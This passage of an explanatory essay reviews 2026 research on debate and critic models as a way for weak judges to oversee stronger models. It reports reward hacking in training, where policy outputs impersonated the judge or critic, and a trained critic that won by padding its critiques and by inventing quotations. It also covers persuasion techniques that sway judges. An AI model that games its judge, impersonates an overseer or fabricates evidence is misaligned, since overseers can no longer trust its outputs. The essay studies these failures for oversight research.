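In the later paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual puzzles. One model defended its answer either unopposed or facing a critic, which was free to agree with the answer. In three of five pairings, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. It had no effect in the other two.

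In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can measure the critic's advantage and the judge's checking in advance. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, so further rounds of argument may not be worth running when the models aren't being trained.

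Debate can also reward the more persuasive side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. Rewriting one side's speeches with techniques such as jargon, logical fallacies or extra length moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one LLM judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect.

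People can still benefit from debate overall. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debates about scientific and technological developments raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among LLM judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop could be due to chance.

### Training the critic along with the policy

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the strongest evidence so far that debate can reduce reward hacking during training, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model wrote solutions as "Alice" and criticized them as "Bob". The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favored Alice, Alice's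 reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7 |
| Correct answers | 77.3 |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas with the judge alone it declined after peaking while the reward kept rising. A developer using the critic would therefore not have had to guess when to stop training, even without a way to measure accuracy.

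Part of the benefit may have come from fixing an isolation failure. Without a critic, nearly all of Alice's answers eventually included text that impersonated the judge or Bob. Random markers or stricter roles might have stopped some of this with fewer resources, but the researchers did not test them.

The critic, Bob, also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the question. Giving Alice a chance to reply made up for much of the judge's weakness.

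Bob and Alice are the same model with different prompts, so Bob's critiques are not really independent evidence, and an error that the model can't recognize will get past both. The opposing rewards train Bob to look for errors but don't ensure that it can find them all. A fixed outside critic did no better than no critic, which suggests that the critic has to keep up with the policy. Training the two together is slower, because the researchers used a quarter of the usual learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice.

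### Retraining the judge during training

A developer can update the judge as the policy changes, rather than add a critic. The developer samples recent answers, gets reliable verdicts on them from experts or a reference judge, and trains the judge on its mistakes before continuing.

Another experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggests that this could work. They trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob quickly learned to classify Alice's solutions when acting as the judge, but was slow to learn to convince the fixed judge of the correct verdict. If reliable verdicts are available, training the judge on them may therefore be easier than training a critic to persuade it.

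But the correction is only as good as those verdicts. If a policy has learned to mislead the people who check its answers, retraining on their verdicts teaches the judge the same mistakes. The policy can also find new errors in the judge between updates, and scores from before and after an update are not directly comparable. The DeepMind team expects debate to scale better than repeated updates, because the critic improves as the policy does, but the team did not compare the two methods.

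### Creative writing and advice

Most of these gains come from maths, code and questions with known answers. Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work, and Elasky and colleagues did not test areas such as creative writing. The DeepMind team warns that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when a question has no objectively correct answer.

A program can count a poem's syllables and a search can find copied lines, but neither can establish whether the poem is good. A judge could first write its own poem for comparison, but a good poem need not resemble it. The judges on a panel may share a taste for polished, conventional writing, and a critic can find fault with almost anything.

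Advice usually contains some claims that a judge can check. If someone asks whether to leave a job to care for a parent, a judge can look up the rules on unpaid leave and calculate the lost income. A developer can grade those claims separately, so that a well-written answer doesn't get credit for false ones. But no source can settle how much the person should value a career against time with a parent. On that question, the judge has only its own opinion and the policy's argument.
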